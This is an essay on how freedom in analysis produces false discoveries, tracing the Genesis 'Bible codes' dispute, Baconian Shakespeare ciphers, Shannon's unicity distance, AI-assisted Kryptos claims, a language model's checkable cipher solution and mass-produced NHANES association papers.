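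Even so, McKay and colleagues declined to turn this tally into a probability like the 0.0002 above. Many of the variations overlap, since two similar distance formulas will tend to help or hurt together. A critic can also replace the limit of ten with any number of others, so the tally depends on how many the critic decides to list. They did describe an idealised model in which coin tosses would be the right comparison. It treats each possible experiment as a corner of a many-dimensional cube, with one dimension for every two-way choice, and assumes that two changes which each weaken the result also weaken it together. For a corner picked at random, the number of neighbouring corners with weaker results then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. They could not say how closely the real experiment fitted this model, and left readers to judge. (The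 m-value, a later measure, is the share of all defensible analysis paths that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, whereas the study of variations examines only paths one step away.)

Results can also weaken for an innocent reason, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Schools with the best reading scores one year tend to score a little lower the next, because luck contributed to their first result. McKay accepts in *The Analysis of Variations* that small changes would usually weaken an exceptional result, whether it came from pure luck, selected data or a selected method. This does little to defend the codes, because Witztum denies that the result was luck. If a faint code appears only through a suitable measure, as a defender might say, then Witztum and colleagues must have chosen the suitable version of dozens of details by accident, including a limit they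 introduced to save time.

Witztum accused the critics of picking variations that suited them, such as trying limits of 5 and 15 but not 8 or 13. McKay answered that keeping to round numbers had left them less choice, and that results for neighbouring values fluctuate too much to reveal a trend. Witztum had also not found any variation that the critics should have included and that contradicted their conclusion.

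### Tuning by way of the names

Hebrew has at least eight ways of writing a day and month, and Witztum and colleagues used three of them. McKay and colleagues tested each form alone. Each figure below is the best of the correct pairing's four ranks divided by the total number of pairings, so 0.000017 means a rank of 17 in a million.

| Form of the date | Used in 1994? | First list | Second list |
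|---|---|---|---|
| "1 May" | yes | 0.166 | 0.000017 |
| "on 1 May" | yes | 0.000008 | 0.0088 |
| "1 in May" | yes | 0.0061 | 0.0088 |
| "on 1 in May" | no | 0.068 | 0.429 |
| "1 of May" ("of" as a prefix) | no | 0.582 | 0.274 |
| "on 1 of May" ("of" as a prefix) | no | 0.282 | 0.618 |
| "1 of May" ("of" as a word) | no | 0.712 | 0.046 |
| "on 1 of May" ("of" as a word) | no | 0.468 | 0.136 |
| As the encyclopedia writes each date | partly | 0.071 | 0.278 |

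Each of the three date forms used in the experiment did very well in at least one of the two lists, and the other five failed. Witztum defended the three as the most common. McKay, in *The Choice of Date Forms*, counted date forms in the database of responsa and found 1,296 cases of "on 1 in May", which the experiment omitted, and 481 of "on 1 May", which it used.

The two lists also succeeded through different date forms. Most of the second list's success came from "1 May", which fails in the first list. The first list's success came mainly from "on 1 May", which is about a thousand times weaker in the second. If the second list had confirmed a real effect in the first, one would expect the same form to work best in both.

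The eight forms can be combined in 2⁸ − 1 = 255 ways, and the original three forms gave the best permutation result of all 255 for the second list. Witztum and colleagues had already chosen these three for the first list, so they could not have chosen them to suit the second. McKay thinks the most likely explanation is a bias towards names that happened to work well with those forms.

McKay and colleagues distinguish such indirect tuning from direct tuning, in which someone tries several options and keeps the best. For example, someone might measure ten possible spellings of a rabbi's name against the date written as "1 May" and keep the three that come closest. If a critic later rewrites the date as "1 of May", those three spellings lose their advantage and the result weakens. It will look as though someone had compared the two forms of the date, even if nobody considered the second. The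 same reasoning applies to the distance formula and the limit on skips, which is why the critics did not accuse anyone of testing dozens of formulas.

The *War and Peace* list is a check on this reasoning, because Bar-Natan and McKay had tuned its names and almost nothing else. When McKay plotted the list's result for different limits on the number of ELSs, the result was strongest at a limit near ten, as in Genesis.

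McKay later conceded that tuning the names might not fully explain the result. The preprints for the two lists describe the distance measure differently. The program that Witztum and colleagues distributed does not reproduce the distances they had printed, and they could not supply the earlier program. Some of the changes may have corrected errors, but nobody knows whether those corrections were made without regard to their effect on the result. The measure may therefore have been tuned directly to some degree, though McKay saw no way to determine how much.

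### Two lists that agreed too closely

The second list's P₂ of 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ was very close to the first list's 1.29 × 10⁻⁹, a ratio of 1.12. To find out how unusual this was, McKay and colleagues pooled the 66 rabbis and repeatedly split them at random into groups of 34 and 32. The median ratio between the two groups' P₂ values was about 700, and fewer than one split in a hundred gave a ratio as small as 1.12.

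A real code might explain why both lists succeeded, but not why they succeeded equally well. Someone who adjusted the second list until its result matched the first list's would produce this agreement. This explanation is more plausible because the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found that scientists expect a replication to resemble the original more closely than sampling error allows.

The critics had noticed the coincidence before they tested it, so their test is also open to the problem of forking paths, and they warned against concluding much from it. They found a second case in an experiment by Harold Gans, then at the US National Security Agency. Gans used the same rabbis but replaced their dates with the cities where they were born or died. The results for the two lists agreed so closely that fewer than 0.2% of random splits did as well. This was not a fully independent test, because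 Gans had reused the original names.

### New names from an independent expert

Witztum and colleagues had refused to produce a third list, so McKay and colleagues enlisted Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history at Tel Aviv University, to supply new names. Emanuel had not seen the original names.

In the first experiment, Emanuel chose appellations for the 32 rabbis of the second list, using professional judgement and consulting another historian, David Assaf. The best of the four ranks was 0.233, meaning that about 23% of all pairings did at least as well as the correct one. In a second experiment, on 26 rabbis with shorter entries in the encyclopedia, the best rank was 0.404. For the third, Emanuel studied the first list and followed its practices in choosing appellations for the 33 rabbis who properly met the criteria for the second list. The best rank was 0.254. None of these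 figures includes the Bonferroni correction for taking the best of four ranks, which would make the results even weaker.

McKay and colleagues then pointed out that Emanuel had used fewer definite articles than the first list and had sometimes shortened "Rabbi" to a single letter. After some revisions, the best rank was 0.017, or 0.066 with the correction. This was the closest Emanuel's names came to success, and it followed an intervention by the experimenters. The corrected figure is still about 4,000 times weaker than the published result. With the test Diaconis originally proposed, the revised list gave 0.647 or 0.743, depending on how one combines the distances for each rabbi.

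Witztum argued that the critics should have kept all the original rabbis, so he restored two who did not meet the stated criteria. He wrote that a conversation with Emanuel had "helped us to deduce" their appellations. McKay and Kalai report in *Replication of the famous rabbis experiment* that Emanuel had already supplied the appellations and had spelled the name Ayash with two yods. Witztum spelled it with one, which gave a stronger result. Emanuel stood by the spelling with two yods, citing the rabbi's tombstone and the title pages of the rabbi's books.

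According to Emanuel, Witztum had also tried several times to get other spellings changed or names added. McKay and Kalai suggest that similar conversations with Havlin in the 1980s would explain the entire Genesis result. No record of such conversations exists, so this is a guess. But an expert's list could plausibly lose its independence this way while everyone involved believes they are correcting mistakes.

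A better objection was that Emanuel had supplied fewer names, which would give a real effect less chance to appear. Witztum calculated that Emanuel's names did about as well as a random selection of the same size from the original list. McKay and Kalai instead compared them with the original names that Emanuel had left out, which were nearly equal in number, and found that Emanuel's did 250 times worse. An expert who lists only a few names tends to choose the well-known ones, and Witztum had often defended names by their popularity, so a real code should have produced a stronger result for Emanuel's names. The effect instead came from the more obscure names, where a compiler has the most freedom. McKay and Kalai admit they have no rigorous way to attach a probability to the factor of 250.

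Witztum applied the study of variations to Emanuel's list and claimed that it also appeared tuned. McKay replied that simply counting overlapping variations is invalid, and that a fairly low result will usually weaken a little through regression to the mean. Emanuel's list also shows no peak near the limit of ten. McKay's reply is sound, but it also means that a lopsided count of variations cannot by itself prove that anyone tuned the Genesis list.

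Other replications gave the experimenters fewer choices. McKay and colleagues report that when the year was used instead of the day and month, the best of six ranks was 0.050 for the first list and 0.053 for the second. Titles of the rabbis' books gave 0.981 and 0.228. The original names and dates also failed in the other four books of the Torah. The lowest rank was 0.0046, for the first list in Numbers, but this was the best of 32 (four measures, two lists and four books), and the Bonferroni correction raises it to about 0.15.

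Witztum and colleagues had meanwhile described seven more experiments in unpublished papers, and reported success in six. The one failure was a test of female names that copied an earlier test of male names. It was also the only one of the seven whose design left them no choices. One of the reported successes was on the nations listed in Genesis 10. *On the Witztum-Rips-Rosenberg Sample of Nations* (Bar-Natan, 1998) found that almost every variation of that experiment made the result worse.

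The Genesis result is also hard to reconcile with the history of the text, because adding or deleting a single letter destroys every ELS that spans that point. When McKay and colleagues deleted ten letters at random places in Genesis, the second list's result weakened by an average factor of 4,000, and deleting 50 letters eliminated it. Surviving fragments of Genesis among the Dead Sea Scrolls differ from the modern text by between one letter in 1,200 and one in 20. Even the lower rate would mean about 65 differences over the whole book, though insertions and deletions partly cancel out. Gans answered, in a passage that *Brief notes on Gans' Primer* reproduces, that the evidence concerns only the text as it stands today. That reply defends the statistical result but doesn't explain how a code could have entered the text or survived in it.

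### The committee at the Hebrew University

Gans's experiment with cities had seemed to provide separate support for the codes. But the data came from Zvi Inbal, a lecturer on the codes and a friend of Witztum, and Gans received the complicated rules for compiling it only after running the experiment. Barry Simon, a mathematician at Caltech, designed a simpler version that used every city in each rabbi's encyclopedia entry exactly as printed, and it found no evidence of the codes.

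A committee at the Hebrew University, with members from both sides, then tried to settle the question. Aumann chaired it, and the other members were Rips, Bar-Natan, Hillel Furstenberg and Isaak Lapides. They designed two experiments. One followed Gans's rules closely but took its data from human experts instead of encyclopedias, and the other was a new design on the same theme. Furstenberg chose the experts and kept their identities from the other members. The experts did not know how anyone would analyse their lists.

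*The Gans Report* (Bar-Natan, 2002) says the correct pairing ranked 463,406th out of a million in the fresh experiment and 578,075th in the replication. McKay did the calculations and Witztum confirmed them. McKay's *The rise and fall of the Gans experiment* gives the replication result as 0.617 instead of 0.578 (the rank divided by a million), but success would have required a value below 0.001.

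The committee's work had faults. One expert supplied cities for Rabbi Shabazi instead of Rabbi Sharabi, and conceded several other errors. The committee's representatives instructed some experts orally and later could not remember exactly what they had asked. *The Secret Life of Numbers* (Szpiro, 2006) recounts that Lapides refused to sign the report and two other members had already left, so only Aumann and Furstenberg issued it.

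McKay tested whether mistakes could explain the failure by scrambling the letters in a growing share of Gans's place names. The result fell to the committee's level only at error rates far higher than the differences between the two data sets. McKay also compared the names that only Gans had used, which ranked 4th in a million in Gans's test, with those that only the committee's side had produced, which ranked 996,092nd. Errors would make names give results like random ones, but the committee-only names did worse than almost all random pairings, as one would expect if somebody had rejected names for performing badly. A rank that low would occur by chance about once in 250 times, so McKay calls it only some support for that explanation.

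*Analyses of the "Gans" Committee Report*, by Aumann, Furstenberg and colleagues, contains four separate opinions. Witztum's included a repaired version of the fresh experiment. It used three special names for Jewish communities, added a word for "community of" before each place name, and followed spelling rules that the committee had adopted for the other experiment. The correct pairing then ranked between 602nd and about 6,100th in a million, depending on the version and the measure. Witztum gave a reason for each repair, but he made them all after seeing the expert's list, when he could have chosen other repairs with equally good reasons, so the improvement cannot count as confirmation.

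Aumann wrote that for many years there had seemed to be "an ironclad case" for the codes. The critics convinced him that someone could have manipulated the data, but not that anyone had. He had come to know people on both sides and found the accusations hard to believe, but he found the codes even harder to believe. He added that a scientific result cannot depend on whether the researchers are judged honest, and he concluded that the codes were improbable. Furstenberg thought the committee's design was close to the best possible, but noted that a failed test can never refute the codes, since nobody knows which facts a divine author would have chosen to encode, or in what form.

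### Later defences

Kass, the journal's editor, wrote in 1999 that McKay and colleagues appeared to have solved the puzzle. Wilson (2019) agreed in a review, *Bible Code, Revisited*. Wilson thought that Rips's group had since improved its methods by fixing the range of skips and the comparison texts in advance, but that its choice of key words was still open to manipulation.

Witztum has continued to defend the original list. In *סיגנל של מערכת צפני ELS* (in Hebrew), Witztum (2020) proposes doubling the length of the text to distinguish a tuned list from a real code. If someone has fitted names to the first 78,064 letters, the next 78,064 should add only noise. The *War and Peace* list did weaken, by a factor of at least 1,000 on both P₁ and P₂. On the opening of the Torah, the Genesis list became about 2,300 times stronger on P₁, which counts the small distances. Witztum compared this with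 texts whose second half he had scrambled, and fewer than one in 1,000 of them showed as large an increase.

In the same test, however, the Genesis list's result on P₂ became about five times weaker. Because Witztum had left out the appellations made of "Rabbi" and a first name, this P₂ was the same statistic that had produced the figure of 1 in 60,000. The method takes whichever of the two measures improves more. Witztum treated the scrambled texts in the same way, so the comparison allows for that choice. But P₁ is erratic: when McKay gave every rabbi on the first list an extra "date" of six random letters, P₁ improved by a factor of 1,000 about 1% of the time. The new test also uses the old names, so it cannot replace a fresh list from someone who does not know which names will succeed.

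## Ciphers in Shakespeare and the test of a unique solution

The argument about hidden messages in Shakespeare is older than the one about the Genesis codes and needed hardly any statistics, whereas the Genesis argument was about probabilities and both sides needed computers. Since the 1850s, some writers have believed that Francis Bacon, the philosopher and statesman, wrote Shakespeare's plays, and some of them searched the text for his confession. Codebreakers judged claims to have found hidden messages by asking whether the same method could have produced a different message.

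### Donnelly's word counts

Ignatius Donnelly, a former US congressman, argued over almost a thousand pages in *The great cryptogram* (1888) that Bacon had hidden a secret history in the First Folio, the collected edition of 1623. He extracted this history mainly from the two parts of *Henry IV* by counting words. In one passage of this history, a courtier complains that "Shak'st-spurre" never wrote a word of the plays. For each count, Donnelly started with one of five "root numbers", such as 505 or 516, and subtracted other numbers based on features of the page, such as its italic or hyphenated words. He then counted off the remainder from the top or bottom of a column or the start of a scene. He counted sometimes forwards and sometimes backwards, and he included words in brackets in some counts but skipped them in others.

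Even a simplified version of this system gives 5 × 10 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 800 ways of reaching the next word, from five root numbers, ten numbers to subtract, four starting points, two directions and two ways of treating hyphenated words. If one word in fifty on the page would continue the sentence sensibly, about sixteen of those counts will land on a suitable word. Donnelly could shape the story without noticing, because the arithmetic was correct for every word he chose. Readers could not check how he had chosen among the counts, and a reviewer in The Spectator complained in May 1888 that he had supplied only "a half-account of his methods".

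Other people used Donnelly's method and found different messages. *The Little Cryptogram*, Pyle's parody from the same year, applied it to six pages of *Hamlet* and found a prophecy that "Don nill he", a politician and mountebank, would work out the secret of the play. Nicholson's *No cipher in Shakespeare* used Donnelly's own pages and root numbers and obtained the opposite message, that "Master Will-I-am Shak'st-spurre" had written the play. Although neither parody proves that Bacon hid nothing, both show that Donnelly's method would have produced a message whether or not Bacon had hidden one, much as the rabbis' names could be made to succeed in *War and Peace*.

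### Gallup's two typefaces

Elizabeth Wells Gallup, an American teacher, had a stronger case, because she used a cipher that Bacon himself invented. It represents each letter by a group of five a's and b's, with A as aaaaa, B as aaaab, C as aaaba, and so on. Five places with two options each give 32 groups, enough for the 24 letters of Bacon's alphabet. A printer can then hide a message in any text five times as long by setting it in two slightly different typefaces, one for a and one for b. If the "h" and the first "a" of "Shall" are in the second typeface, the word reads abbaa, which stands for N.

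Anyone who can tell the typefaces apart will read the same message. Gallup examined the italic letters in the Folio and other books of the period. From 1899 she published long messages in which Bacon claimed to be the son of Queen Elizabeth and the author of works credited to Marlowe, Spenser and Shakespeare.

Gallup had difficulty sorting the letters into two groups. Printers of the time used worn and mixed type on damp paper, so italic letters vary in many ways and do not divide neatly. If the "a" in "Shall" is doubtful, the word could be abbaa, which stands for N, or abaaa, which stands for I. A second doubtful letter makes four readings possible. William and Elizebeth Friedman, who later became two of the most accomplished codebreakers in the United States, thought the messages rambled because Gallup had a small choice at each letter, and the half-finished sentence influenced how she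 classified the type that came next.

The Friedmans knew her work firsthand because they began their careers at Riverbank Laboratories, a private research estate in Illinois, where their job was to evaluate such ciphers. Colombo (2026) argues that their criticism of the Baconians helped form the standards of modern cryptanalysis, the breaking of ciphers.

### The Friedmans' criteria

In 1957 the couple published *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined*. William had already led the team that broke Japan's "Purple" cipher, as Time's *Education* column noted when the book came out. They asked whether anyone had deciphered anything, not whether Bacon was a plausible author, and set out conditions that a solution has to meet.

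*A Demonstrably Valid Cipher*, a web page that applies the Friedmans' methods, explains that the plain text (the message before encryption) must be grammatical and mean something, but need not be true. Bacon might have lied in cipher, and a codebreaker has no special knowledge of whether he did. Grammar matters because it limits what a decipherer can accept. Láng, in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* (2025), imagines someone who reads an unknown script as a string of nouns with no grammar. Any text would fit the symbols under this method, so a rival could read them as a list of demons.

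The key must also be fixed, and the decipherer must apply it without exceptions. A key is whatever the recipient needs besides the encrypted text, such as a table of letters or a rule for counting. Donnelly's subtractions are each simple, but they fail this test because they change. Finally, another person who applies the same key must reach the same solution. Gallup's readings fail because a second reader would sort the doubtful letters differently.

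*Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, printed in Venice in 1499, passes all of these tests. The first letters of its 38 chapters, in order, spell a Latin sentence meaning that Brother Francesco Colonna greatly loved Polia, the heroine. The rule leaves no choice of letters, so every reader gets the same sentence.

The Friedmans also wrote parodies. Using another Baconian's method on a page of *Julius Caesar*, they extracted the message "Theodore Roosevelt is the true author of this play". Such parodies are persuasive, but each new method takes more work to parody, and a claimant can always reply that the critic misapplied the rules. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims* (2026), adds that claimants tend to find the criticism "too much freedom" subjective and unfair, and proposes that they calculate how much freedom their methods allow instead.

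### How much text a key needs

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, calculated how long an encrypted message must be before only one solution is likely to make sense. He mentioned the Bacon–Shakespeare ciphers as a case where clever analysts might have read a solution into the text.

In simple substitution, each letter of the alphabet always stands for one other letter, so there are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. Shannon measured uncertainty in base-2 logarithms, so one bit is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. The uncertainty of the key, H, is log₂ 26! = 88.4 bits.

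English text limits which keys can work. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. Real English carries perhaps 1.5 bits per letter, because a reader can often guess what comes next. The difference, about 3.2 bits, is the redundancy per letter, D. Of all possible strings of n letters, only a share of about 2⁻ᴰⁿ is readable English, and the number of wrong keys that give a readable message is therefore about

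2ᴴ × 2⁻ᴰⁿ = 2ᴴ⁻ᴰⁿ

This number falls to one when n = H/D, a length Shannon called the unicity distance. For simple substitution it is 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. With 20 letters, about 22 million wrong keys would give readable English, though many of them give the same message because so short a text does not use the whole alphabet. With 40 letters, the expected number of such keys is less than one in 800 billion. Shannon found that this agreed with experience, since a solver can usually find several solutions for 20 letters but almost never more than one for 30.

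The threshold depends on the estimate of redundancy. Shapiro uses 3.53 bits and gets 25 letters, then recommends adding a safety margin of perhaps 50%. The margin should be larger if the plain text has misspellings and clumsy grammar.

A short ciphertext can pass the test of a unique solution if the cipher has few possible keys. Someone wrote "YB: YRFGRE" in the margin of an early copy of Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*. Moving each letter twelve places along the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives "LO: LESTER", or Lord Leicester, the queen's favourite. An eight-letter solution would be worthless if any letter could stand for any other, but a 24-letter alphabet can be shifted in only 24 ways. Shapiro generously allows 10,000 meaningful eight-letter messages among the 110 billion possible ones, and calculates a chance of about 1 in 458,000 that any shift would produce one by accident. This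 figure assumes the solver would not have tried a more flexible cipher if every shift had failed.

### When the rules cost more than the message

For an ordinary cipher, a longer text eventually leaves only one solution, because the key stays the same while the evidence grows. But if the decipherer makes a new choice at every letter, the freedom to fit a false solution grows with the text too. With c bits of free choice per letter of the message, the expected number of false solutions becomes 2ᴴ⁺ᶜⁿ⁻ᴰⁿ, and the unicity distance becomes H/(D − c). For simple substitution, a choice between two options at each letter (c = 1) raises the unicity distance from 28 letters to 40, and eight options (c = 3) raise it to 442. Ten options amount to 3.3 bits, more than the redundancy of a letter, so the expected number of false solutions never falls, however long the text. The same is true of Gallup's cipher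 when four of every five type forms are doubtful.

A sixteenth-century French dialogue on love appeared under a pseudonym, but the first letters of the fourteen lines of a prefatory poem spell "Thomas Sebillet". Shapiro reckons that there are ten places to look for such a name if the book has five such poems and either the first or the last letters of the lines would count. If the searcher can instead pick any of the first ten letters of each line, there are 10¹⁴ possible selections, or 46.5 bits of freedom, while fourteen letters of English have only 44.8 bits of redundancy. The searcher should then expect about three readable messages by chance, and probably more, because letters taken from a poem have roughly the right frequencies.

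The same test can be stated as a comparison of lengths. A pattern is worth believing only if it shortens the description of the text by more than the length of its rules. The sentence in the initials of the *Hypnerotomachia* saves about 38 × 3.2 = 122 bits compared with 38 unrelated letters. Even if a searcher had tried a thousand equally simple rules, identifying the one that worked would take only 10 bits. Donnelly's method fails the test because his instructions were longer than a plain copy of the message. Picking one of 800 counts for each word takes 9.6 bits, while naming one of 500 different words on a page takes 9.0.

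This is closely related to the Bonferroni correction. Ten bits of rules correspond to 1,024 tests, and multiplying a p-value by 1,024 removes ten bits of evidence. An advantage of the cipher version is that it corrects for every path the rules allow, including those the searcher never tried. However, somebody must still decide which rules count as equally simple, and a claimant can leave choices out of the list.

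A comparison with other texts can catch such omissions. R. H. Winnick noticed that three lines of Shakespeare's sonnets each contain the letters of "Wriothesley", the surname of the Earl of Southampton, twice over. Winnick then checked a control corpus of sonnets by other poets and found such lines about equally often, but kept to the claim, arguing that the three lines were especially important poetically. Shapiro calls this special pleading, since a critic can find something important about almost any line. Claimants' calculations also tend to cover only the name they found, although any of a hundred other names would have satisfied them equally.

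### Chatbots and Kryptos

Kryptos is a copper sculpture with four encrypted passages that the artist Jim Sanborn installed at CIA headquarters in 1990. At least three separate efforts solved the first three passages, according to Scientific American's *How the World’s Most Famous Code Was Cracked*, so those solutions pass the Friedmans' test of independent agreement. No one has solved the fourth passage, K4, which has only 97 letters.

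After chatbots became popular, Sanborn began to receive many more supposed solutions. He told the journalist Steven Levy that people who used AI were "totally convinced that they cracked Kryptos during breakfast" (Boing Boing, 2025). In messages reprinted by Gizmodo, one sender announced a solution "in days with Grok 3" and another said it had taken three hours. Sanborn received so many inquiries that he charged $50 for each submission (WBUR, 2025).

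In principle, K4's 97 letters are enough to recognise a correct answer. They contain about 310 bits of redundancy, enough to identify a repeating key of up to about 66 random letters. But a random key as long as the message can turn K4 into any 97-letter sentence. A chatbot has the same freedom, though less obviously, if it can choose its own key and add another step whenever the output is gibberish. Sanborn had also released the words "BERLIN CLOCK" and "EAST NORTHEAST" as clues. Solvers build these 24 letters into their answers, so only the other 73 can count as evidence that an answer is correct.

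People can produce such solutions without AI. *Kryptos K4 Plaintext* (Belanger, 2025) lists at least nine steps, one of which applies 27 keys at once from two poems by Wordsworth. In the last step, the solver extracts the message from a 17-layer grid, using markers and further keys to "guide selection". If the solver can still choose any layer at each position, that choice gives the solver 4.1 bits of freedom per letter, more than the redundancy of English.

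Sanborn could reject wrong answers at once because he knew the right one. Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA’s Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years* describes how two journalists, Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne, also learned it in September 2025. They saw in an auction listing that the Smithsonian Institution held some of Sanborn's coding charts. Byrne photographed the papers, and Kobek realised that some taped-together scraps contained the plain text. Sanborn, who had put the scraps in the archive by mistake, confirmed that the text was genuine.

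Kobek and Byrne had excellent evidence for the words, but it came from documents. They could not show how to get those words from the 97 letters on the sculpture. Elonka Dunin, who helps run a large group of Kryptos enthusiasts, said that people who claim a solution but cannot show the method "just get booed out of the room". That November, Sanborn maintained that K4 "has not been solved or decrypted", according to Scientific American's *Final Clues to Mystery of CIA Kryptos Puzzle Released*.

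The investment firm Paradigm then took over the secret and built an automatic check. Sanborn typed the plain text into a computer that stored only a kind of fingerprint of it, from which nobody can recover the words. Solvers pay $1 to compare an answer with the fingerprint, which discourages them from submitting millions of guesses. In 2026 Paradigm's *Project Kryptos* reported an "explosion" of AI-assisted attempts, none of them successful. The check reliably detects a false plain text, but it does not test how a solver found the answer, so anyone who had read the scraps in the archive could pass it.

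### A cipher that a language model solved

Elsewhere, language models have become very good at solving ciphers. Since mid-September 2026, people using AI have cracked most of a well-known list of unsolved ciphers kept by the Japanese patent engineer Satoshi Tomokiyo, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). An overseer therefore cannot dismiss a solution just because a chatbot produced it.

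Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, describes a solution that anyone can test. The seventeenth-century Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart ended a book with two lines of 32 numbers each, just after 32 numbered paragraphs. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 found the rule in 44 minutes. The first number in a line refers to a word in the first paragraph, the second to a word in the second paragraph, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II, whom Urquhart supported. The message's 64 letters have about 205 bits of redundancy. If the model had tried a million rules of similar complexity before finding this one, the search would account for only 20 of those bits.

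The model then applied the same idea to a longer cipher in another of Urquhart's books, using pages instead of paragraphs. This was a useful test because the numbers in this cipher had not been used to find the rule. Láng recommends the same check for simpler ciphers, where anyone can try a proposed key on a different part of the text.

The second solution is less tidy. Of 275 readable positions, 231 lead exactly to the expected word, but the other 44 miss by one to three words. Nine more letters give nothing intelligible, and the page numbers shift by one partway through. The Friedmans' rule against exceptions would seem to exclude this solution, but here the exceptions can be measured against the evidence. Specifying which 44 positions are wrong takes about 170 bits, and specifying the size and direction of each miss takes another 114. The 275 letters have some 880 bits of redundancy, so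 these corrections use up about a third of the evidence. The model attributed the misses to the digital transcription it had used, for instance to the way it divides hyphenated words. Someone with a printed copy of the 1652 book could check this.

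## Mass searches of public databases: health surveys and DNA

Anyone with a copy of Urquhart's book can check the rule that Claude found for the book's cipher. Scientific databases rarely allow such a direct check, so how badly a search of one can mislead people depends on how hard it is to test the findings another way. That difficulty varied widely between two recent searches. In one, researchers searched an American health survey for links between single factors and diseases, and published hundreds of papers that nobody could quickly confirm or refute. In the other, AI agents searched DNA databases and found what looked like an unknown molecular system, and scientists could examine parts of it in a laboratory.

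### One factor, one disease

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of people in the United States. It runs in two-year cycles, with a target of about 10,000 new participants in each. The 2021–2023 cycle has over 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free software extracts the tables automatically. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* warns that "enterprising groups" can correlate the variables with one another and look for significant results without starting from a hypothesis.

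Seven hundred variables form 244,650 pairs. If none of them were related, tests at the 5% threshold would still produce about 12,000 significant correlations. A researcher can also choose which years to include, and the ten surveys from 1999 to 2018 alone contain 55 possible runs of one or more consecutive surveys. Many health variables are in fact related, because age, income and weight affect so many of them, so a search of the whole table would also find thousands of correlations that hold in fresh data but reveal little about any disease.

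For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched PubMed and Scopus, two indexes of scientific literature, for published papers of this kind. A paper's title had to contain "NHANES", a form of "correlation" or "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results and a third reviewed their disagreements. They kept original studies that linked a single factor to a health condition and excluded those that analysed several factors together. This left 341 papers in 147 journals, published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024.

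An average of about four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021. There were 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The search probably missed many others because it relied on a few words in the title.

Most of the papers used the same statistical method and changed only the factor and the disease. One research group simultaneously submitted two papers on body shape to different journals, one about calcium deposits in the aorta and the other about cognitive impairment, and both journals accepted. The same variable could also be the predictor in one paper and the outcome in another. One paper used C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, to predict gum disease, while another used health habits to predict C-reactive protein.

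Many papers also reported the same link as another paper. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, a follow-up from December 2025, identified 411 NHANES papers that shared both their factor and their outcome with at least one other paper. Three of these appeared in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the total number of NHANES papers only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182. Three links were each reported in six papers. Papers with overlapping survey years share participants, so their agreement is not replication.

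### Selected years and corrected p-values

Suchak and colleagues checked which years of data were used in 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score calculated from blood cell counts. Four papers used all the years available when they were published, and the other ten used only some. Two papers related the index to diabetes, for which data existed from 1999 to 2020, but one used 2003–2018 and the other 2017–2020. Across all 341 papers, the median was four years of data, or two surveys.

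These choices are forking paths, like the historian's choice of ten years before each war. They do not prove that anyone tried several ranges and kept the best. Some of the 14 papers left out only the latest survey, a much smaller omission than starting in 2017. Suchak and colleagues accept that nobody can tell which authors formed their hypotheses after seeing the results. They object that the authors neither disclosed nor justified the selection.

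Suchak and colleagues then tested how many of the findings on depression, the condition studied most often, would remain significant after a correction for multiple testing. Twenty-eight papers had each reported a significant association with depression, 24 of them in 2023 or 2024, and none had corrected for the tests in the other papers. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as if one team had produced them all, and applied a procedure that limits the false discovery rate even when the tests depend on one another. Thirteen associations remained significant, including those with blood cadmium, vitamin C intake and inflammatory bowel disease. The 15 that did not included those with muscle mass, vitamin D and blood pressure.

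The figure of 13 needs some care because the 28 results were all published successes with p-values below 0.05. The original Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set to a false discovery rate of 5%, accepts every result in a set if the largest p-value is below 0.05, so it would have accepted all 28. Suchak and colleagues used the later Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which is stricter by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, or 3.93. All 15 failures come from that factor, which has the same effect as applying the original procedure to 28 × 3.93 = 110 tests.

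The true total is probably closer to 110 tests than 28, given how many variables the survey has and how seldom researchers publish failed correlations. Suchak and colleagues said they could not determine the number. But if the missing tests found nothing, the original procedure accepts the same 13 associations for any total between 100 and 300.

An association that fails the correction may still be true. Two of the 28 papers concerned physical activity, and both may describe the same real tendency, but the one with a p-value below 0.001 passed and the one with a p-value of 0.032 did not. An association that passes is not necessarily useful either. NHANES measures each person once, so its data cannot easily show whether inactivity contributes to depression or depression makes people less active.

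### How much of this was AI?

Suchak and colleagues describe the increase as an "explosion of AI-assisted productivity", but they did not test whether anyone used AI. They infer AI use from the timing, the repetitive format and the availability of software that feeds the survey data directly into a programming environment.

The release of ChatGPT only partly fits the timing of the increase. Their figures imply that the number of papers tripled in 2022, from 11 the year before, but ChatGPT did not appear until the end of that November. Much larger increases followed over the next two years, when language models could have helped with both the code and the writing. An ordinary program that loops through the variables would have been enough for the search itself.

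The growth in papers has other possible explanations, which overlap with AI use. Only two of the 25 papers from 2014–2020 had a primary author affiliation in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 onwards. Suchak and colleagues mention incentives to publish in China and say a few small groups may have been exploiting the data. They also suspect paper mills, covert businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts, though they do not attribute any particular paper to one. Their study is good evidence of what happens when searching and writing become easy, but we can learn little from it about how much AI contributed.

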